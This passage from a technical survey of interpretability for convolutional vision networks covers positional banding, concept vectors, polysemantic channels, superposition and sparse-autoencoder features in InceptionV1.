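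AlexNet has no such bands. Its dense layer connects directly to the last convolutional layer, and the dense weights vary strongly with vertical position. AlexNet therefore seems to handle vertical position in the dense layer, while the banded networks handle it in the filters.

To find out what causes the bands, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network with six groups of convolutions, global average pooling and one dense layer. They trained it on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time.

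| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands |
| Images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical bands |
| No global average pooling | No bands |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands, but clear bands in the layer before |

The rotation experiment shows that the bands come from the photographs, not from a fault in the code. Photographs have a typical vertical order, with sky above ground and heads above feet, but most scenes look just as natural when mirrored left to right. The pooling experiment suggests that the bands preserve information about this vertical order that averaging would destroy. Row averaging keeps vertical position for the dense layer, so Petrov and colleagues were surprised to find bands in the previous layer.

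They repeated the rotation and the removal of global pooling in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, training each network from scratch. The results were the same, except that VGG-19 kept its bands when global pooling was removed. The comparisons are visual, and Petrov and colleagues do not measure how much the bands help accuracy.

A banded filter preserves weight sharing, because the network applies the same stripes at every position. The stripes encode vertical order, which can survive averaging. For example, in a column of four positions with a sky channel and a grass channel, a filter could add the sky activation one position above to the grass activation one position below, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, with zeros beyond the ends of the column.

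| Column, top to bottom | Sky | Grass | Output | Mean of sky | Mean of grass | Mean of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upside down | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Turning the image upside down leaves the means of the sky and grass channels unchanged but changes the mean of the output channel. The output channel means "sky above grass" wherever it is active. An analyst can still treat it as one detector, but should expect it to be active mostly in the part of the map where sky usually meets ground.

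Relative and absolute position are hard to separate this late in a network, though. On a map seven rows high, a filter five rows high extends past the border when centred on four of the seven rows. Some of the bands could therefore work with the padding, which can itself mark position in a way that survives pooling.

### Letting the filter vary with position

Banding shows that position is useful even in a network that shares its weights. In *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*, Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) asked whether networks would do better with less weight sharing. They point out that sky and ground may need different filters, although there is little reason to vary the filters within the sky.

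Their layer learns K complete sets of filters and blends them differently at each position:

F(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Fₖ

Here Fₖ is one set of filters, and the blending weights wₖ(i, j) at each position are positive and sum to 1. With K = 1, every position uses the same filters. Larger values of K allow more variation, up to a separate set of filters for every position. To save parameters, the layer computes the blending weights from one learned number for each row and one for each column. It also adds a bias that varies with position.

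Elsayed and colleagues trained small networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, followed by global average pooling and a dense layer. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, when they changed only the third layer.

| Third layer | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 98.84% | 78.80% | 96.66% |
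| Blended filters | 99.51% | 82.70% | 97.73% |
| Blend chosen for each image | 99.57% | 84.91% | 97.49% |
| Separate filters at every position | 99.10% | 71.86% | 97.31% |
| Ordinary convolution with more channels | 99.10% | 82.40% | 97.20% |

Partial sharing did better than full sharing on all three datasets. A layer with no sharing did much worse on CIFAR-10, probably because it had too many weights for the amount of data. Changing the third layer helped more than changing the first or second, which makes sense because receptive fields there are larger and cover more of the image's layout.

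The best K was highest for the faces, which are roughly aligned, and lowest for CIFAR-10, where objects are only loosely centred. When the researchers placed the faces at random positions in a larger frame, the network with a fixed blend became less accurate, but a network that chose the blend for each image was hardly affected. So the benefit of a fixed blend seems to depend on similar content appearing in similar places.

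An ordinary convolution with a position-dependent bias in the first layer achieved about 40% to 80% of the improvement, depending on the dataset, so information about position was evidently useful even without filters that vary by position. Giving the network pixel coordinates as extra input channels also helped, but less than blended filters did.

On ImageNet the advantage was small. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced all the 3 by 3 convolutions in a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.1% with a fixed blend and to 77.8% with a blend chosen for each image. A wider ordinary convolutional network with a similar number of parameters reached 78.5%.

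The result with wider networks is encouraging for analysts because a network with enough channels can use one for a pattern that occurs in skies and another for a pattern that occurs on the ground, and apply both everywhere. Each channel can then have a single description even though it is active mainly in one region. A narrow network may have to reuse its channels more. The CoinRun layer had only 32 channels, which may help explain why one direction responded to both coins and the speed display, though nobody seems to have tested this.

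### Concept vectors that depend on position

Analysts can also introduce position dependence themselves when they search for a concept in a layer. A concept activation vector is a direction in the layer's activations that separates images with a chosen concept, such as stripes, from other images. To find one, researchers run both sets of images through the network, train a linear classifier on the layer's activations, and use the classifier's weights as the vector. If they train the classifier on the entire activation map, it has a separate weight for every neuron and can weight the same channel differently at different positions.

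Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether this happens. They generated images of simple shapes and trained vectors for stripes anywhere, stripes on the left and stripes on the right. To see which positions a vector v depends on, they calculated its size at each one:

S(p) = √(Σ_c v(c, p)²)

When stripes could appear anywhere in the examples, S was about the same at all positions, at least when averaged over several training runs. When the stripes appeared on only one side, S was large on that side and close to zero on the other.

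An uneven S is good evidence that a vector depends on position, but an even S does not rule this out, because squaring removes the signs. In the two-position example, a vector with weights +1 and −1 has S = 1 at both positions even though the weights have opposite signs.

Nicolson and colleagues then used the vectors to test how a network uses a concept. For each class, they calculated the share of images in which a small step along the vector would raise the class score. One class was images with striped triangles on the left. For this class, the share was high for the vectors for stripes anywhere and stripes on the left, but the vector for stripes on the right often did no better than vectors from random images. An analyst with only the general stripes vector would have learned that stripes matter, but not that they matter only on the left. Because the researchers defined the class by location,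 this result shows that the test works, but not that ordinary classifiers often behave this way.

Other methods remove position from the vector. *ConEx* (2026) averages each concept vector over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel, and uses these to map where the concept appears in a new image. The map still shows location because the activations keep their positions. But if a channel had weights of +1 at one position and −1 at another, they would average to zero, as the gradients did in Grad-CAM.

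In practice, sharing weights across positions may help more than it hurts. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) compared vectors that have one weight per channel with vectors that have a separate weight for each channel at each position. They trained vectors of both kinds for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each vector. For standard classifiers, using one weight per channel raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%. On images with the background replaced at random, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The share of positive evidence that lay on the object rose from 16.1% to 18.6%.

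This last measure improved for four of the five training methods. For the fifth, which trains vectors to match the object's outline, the share fell slightly, from 23.1% to 22.5%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the network probably encodes concepts in channels, not in combinations of channel and position. Another explanation is that 100 training images are too few to fit a separate weight for every neuron. A vector with one weight per channel has far fewer weights, so it would be less likely to fit coincidences in those images even if the network did encode some concepts by position.

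Their heatmaps also showed, unexpectedly, that vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that padding lets the network mark the corners, because a detector that used sky as a sign of an outdoor scene should respond to the whole sky. Vectors with one weight per channel relied on the corners much less, but still did so to some extent. These vectors give every position the same weight, so the remaining effect must come from activations that differ in the corners, because of either the padding or what photographs usually contain there.

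## Is a channel the right unit once positions have been pooled?

A concept vector with one weight per channel treats all positions alike, but it usually combines many channels. An analyst who labels a single channel a "car detector" assumes that one description fits the channel's neurons at every position, and also that this description names a single feature, meaning one recognisable property of the image, such as a car or a curve. The second assumption could fail even in an ideal network with no borders or strides, because a channel could respond to both cars and cats at every position.

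### Weight sharing favours no particular direction

Weight sharing justifies pooling positions, but it gives no reason to prefer channels to other directions. Let A(c, p) be the activation of channel c at position p, and let a direction have a weight v(c) for each channel. The direction's own map is

D(p) = Σ_c v(c) · A(c, p)

If shifting the image by t shifts every channel's map by t, each term in the sum becomes v(c) · A(c, p − t), so the sum becomes D(p − t). This holds for any weights, including random ones, so every direction is as equivariant as a channel.

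If no nonlinearity separates two layers, an engineer could replace the channels between them without changing what the network computes. Suppose a position has activations of 2 and 1 in two channels, and the next filter adds them to get 3. The engineer could store their sum and difference, 3 and 1, and change the next filter's weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0, which still gives 3. The same replacement works at every position, so the new network still shares its weights across positions.

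In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Mixing the numbers in any invertible way leaves the model's output unchanged if the weights that follow undo the mixing, so there is no reason to expect an individual number to have a meaning.

### Why the nonlinearity favours channels

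Most convolutional layers apply a nonlinearity to each channel separately. If two channels have weighted sums of 3 and −1, a ReLU gives 3 and 0, so their total rises from 2 to 3. If the weighted sums are 1 and 1, the total is 2 both before and after the ReLU. The total of two channels before the ReLU is therefore not enough to predict their total after it, although each channel's weighted sum is enough to predict its own activation.

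Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way. They expect such a basis to make features more likely to line up with channels, but not to guarantee that they will.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tests this idea by applying Network Dissection to networks that lack the usual activation function at the layer under study. As Bau and colleagues had found, rotating AlexNet's channels reduced the number of concepts with a detector. The paper reports no such drop for a modified ResNet-50 or for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, when the activation function was missing. In ConvNeXt, the number of interpretable units rose with rotation. This supports the view that channels are special because of the nonlinearity. However, the networks without it had far fewer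 interpretable units before rotation, which left less room for a drop.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had earlier concluded that channels were not special. It compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions, starting with a network trained on handwritten digits. In both cases, the images in a set seemed to share a meaning, such as a diagonal stroke. But the study judged this by eye, and images that are extreme along any one direction are likely to have something in common.

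*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compares the best single channel for each of five labelled concepts with the best direction after a random rotation. The channel was the better match for most of the concepts. This shows that channels are better than arbitrary directions, but a deliberate search might still find directions that are better than channels. In CoinRun, such a search, using matrix factorisation, found mostly directions that were close to single channels.

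### A channel that passes many tests

The best evidence that a channel can detect one feature comes from the curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these channels detect curves. Synthesised images, photographs and artificially drawn curves all activate them as expected. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond.

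The other three arguments concern the weights. The detectors take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors arranged along a curve, and later channels use them to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and this circuit behaved much like the original.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a rare second kind of image might still activate these channels. They also chose curve detectors for this study, so the result does not show how many other channels would pass the same tests.

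Analysts also have a practical reason to start with channels. *Visualizing Weights* explains that combinations of channels no longer line up with the activation functions, which complicates any analysis of what the next layer computes. If the analyst also chooses different combinations for each channel under study, the results become difficult to fit into one account of the network.

### Channels with several meanings

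Channel 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle property, but feature visualization produced separate patterns for whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A channel that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic.

The coin direction in CoinRun also responded to two unrelated things, coins and the speed display, but the display appeared only in the top left corner, so an analyst could tell them apart by location. Location helps much less with channel 55, because cats and cars can appear in the same parts of a photograph.

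Polysemantic channels make weights harder to read. If two connected channels each have five meanings, the single grid of weights between them stands for 25 possible connections. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the problem is common in the narrow bottleneck layers.

The mixing is not always due to a narrow layer. In InceptionV1, one channel in layer mixed4c detects cars fairly cleanly. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and instead spreads the car information over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves channels for more important tasks. This works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

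### Three features in two channels

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which here means more features than channels. For example, suppose a dog activates channel A, a cat activates channel B, and a car activates both. The next layer has three filters, each one position wide and followed by a ReLU.

| At this position | A | B | Dog: ReLU(A − B) | Cat: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
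|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next layer recovers all three features from two channels except in the last row, where it gives the output for a car when a dog and a cat are at the same position. If each animal appears independently at one position in 100, this error affects about one dog in 100. An analyst who looked only at channel A would find a detector of dogs and cars.

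In this example, averaging the maps too early would make the problem worse. If a row of four positions has a dog at the left end and a cat at the right end, both channels have a mean of 0.25. They have the same means if the row contains only a single car. An analyst with only the channel means cannot tell the two images apart, although the network can, because it combines the channels at each position. The analyst therefore has to separate the channels into features before averaging over positions.

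Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise through training. Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Training penalises reconstruction errors, more heavily for more important features. In one experiment, the model had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

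A version without the ReLU never stored more than two features. Storing an extra feature improves that feature's reconstruction but causes interference, because its direction overlaps with those of other features. The ReLU removes any interference that pushes a reconstructed value below zero. As features become rarer, they are less likely to be present together, so interference does less harm.

The model's features are artificial numbers, and the researchers say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. A polysemantic channel also does not prove superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that single units can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights, and that superposition is a property of a whole layer. Channel 55 on its own is therefore weak evidence. The car detector is more persuasive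 because the network had a fairly clean channel for cars and then mixed it with others, but it is a single case.

### What a sparse autoencoder changes

If features are directions that do not line up with channels, an analyst has to search for them. Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to do this. Applied to a convolutional layer, a sparse autoencoder takes as one sample the vector h(p), which lists the activations of all the channels at position p of one image. It computes

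f = ReLU(E · h(p) + e)

ĥ(p) = D · f + d

where E and D are learned matrices and e and d are learned biases. Each entry of f shows how active one feature is, and the matching column of D, written D(i), is that feature's direction. The set of all directions is called the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h(p) − ĥ(p)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ · ‖D(i)‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which favours explanations that use few features, and λ sets the balance between them.

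In the example with dogs, cats and cars, suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for dog, (0, 1) for cat and (1, 1) for car. The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations (1, 1) exactly as one car, or as a dog plus a cat. The car direction has length √2, so the penalty for using it is 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for using the other two. Training therefore favours the car even when a dog and a cat are both present, so the autoencoder cannot undo the confusion in the table's last row.

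None of the learned quantities depends on the position p. Running the encoder at every position is the same as applying a set of 1 by 1 filters followed by a ReLU, so each feature has its own map and is as equivariant as the channels it comes from. The method no longer assumes that a channel is one feature, but it still treats positions as interchangeable.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

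*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained on 5 billion samples in total. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the 96 channels that come from 5 by 5 filters, and it learned 768 features, eight times the number of channels.

The sampling favoured positions with large activations, because most positions show background and activate the channels only weakly. This saves computation, but positions do not contribute equally. If the main subject is usually near the middle of a photograph, the dictionary will mostly reflect what the middle contains.

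Gorton tested the curve detectors on artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. Some of the features closely matched known curve detector channels. Others responded to orientations between those of the known channels, where there had seemed to be no detector. Researchers could not see these features by examining the channels one at a time.

The autoencoder also divided several polysemantic channels into simpler features. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton found one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. Channel 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and it split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

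Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while that of each single-curve feature rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the features an analyst finds depend partly on the autoencoder's settings.

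Gorton presents these results as examples and does not try to show systematically that features are clearer than channels. The evidence is mainly photographs and synthesised images for selected features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on vision models in which researchers called for further evidence, obtained by changing a feature and observing the effect.

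### Features that cross branches

Most layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the network stacks the branches' channels together. *Branch Specialization* (2021) found that all 30 curve-related channels of mixed3b were in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels. The probability of this by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. This finding was a reason to expect that each feature would stay within one branch, and therefore that an autoencoder could cover one branch at a time.

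Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole of mixed3b and found that this was only partly true. No feature lay entirely in the 5 by 5 branch, and many were spread across branches. The most concentrated had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. So channels carry information about how the layer is organised, but a feature can span several channels and even several branches.

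In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the approach to five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active features at each position and set the rest to zero, rather than penalising activity. Bozoukov took the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph and trained each autoencoder on about a billion samples.

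Some features in mixed4b and mixed4c seemed to detect only animals on the left or right side of the picture, or animals facing left or right. A feature that depended on the side of the picture would be surprising, because the autoencoder applies the same encoder everywhere and receives no position label. Information about position would have to be in the channels already, perhaps because of padding. But an animal on the left of the picture may also be on the left of a neuron's receptive field, and a feature could detect that without information about absolute position. Bozoukov's examples do not separate the two explanations, but pasting the same animal and its surroundings at different places in a larger image would help to do so.

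Colin and colleagues cite a finding that comparing networks by their individual units can hide differences between them, because superposition affects some networks more than others. A network whose channels are hard to understand may therefore have features as clear as another network's, but store them in combinations of channels.

### Families of transformed channels

A channel can also be too small a unit. Ten of the curve-detector channels in mixed3b detect the same curve at different orientations. An analyst who describes them separately writes nearly the same description ten times, much like one who describes a channel's neurons separately.

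In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues describe many such families in InceptionV1. Rotated copies are especially common in early layers. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, while curve detectors need to cover 360. Some families detect the same pattern in different colours, and others detect it at different sizes, usually in different layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs become more common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

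The weights between families have a matching symmetry, similar to the equality of weights at different positions. If T rotates a pattern, the corresponding rule for two channels a and b is

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors with the same orientation, and the grid of weights rotates with the curve. Understanding one connection therefore gives a good idea of the others. Later channels can also combine a family of detectors into one that ignores their differences. For example, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a detector for dog heads facing either way.

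But the architecture guarantees equality only between positions. The network has to learn rotated copies of a feature, and they may not be exact. Olah and colleagues point out that a family can lack a member, or include one with slightly different connections or an exception of its own. They also had to find the families by looking through the channels. An analyst therefore has to test each member of a family separately.

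To check that the families were real, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. It learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. This is encouraging because they had predicted it, but they did not tune the network and its accuracy was very poor.

Some gaps in a family of features may appear only when its members are limited to channels. Gorton's additional curve features fall between the orientations of the known curve detectors, so allowing directions as members makes the family more complete. In that case, the best unit is a set of related directions rather than a channel or a single direction.

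Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, developed a way to find such sets automatically. The method starts with 32 versions of each photograph, made from 16 rotations with and without a reflection. It records the activations of mixed3b at the same point of the scene in every version. A modified sparse autoencoder then predicts the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original photograph alone. Each feature therefore has 32 directions, one for each version.

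Comparing a feature's directions shows its symmetry. For a curve detector, they match only after a full turn, whereas for a line detector they also match after half a turn. To find out whether two features i and j belong to the same family, Gorton computes

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(D(i), g · D(j))

where D(i) now lists all 32 directions of feature i, g rearranges them to match one of the rotations or reflections, and cos is 1 when two lists are proportional. A high value means that one feature is nearly a transformed copy of the other.

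When Gorton plotted the features by this similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had identified by hand. The clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, Gorton compared the plots by eye, and the ordinary autoencoder's features were plotted with a different similarity measure, which may account for some of the improvement. Gorton also sampled only positions inside a circle, to avoid edge effects when the image was rotated, so the results do not cover the corners of the map.
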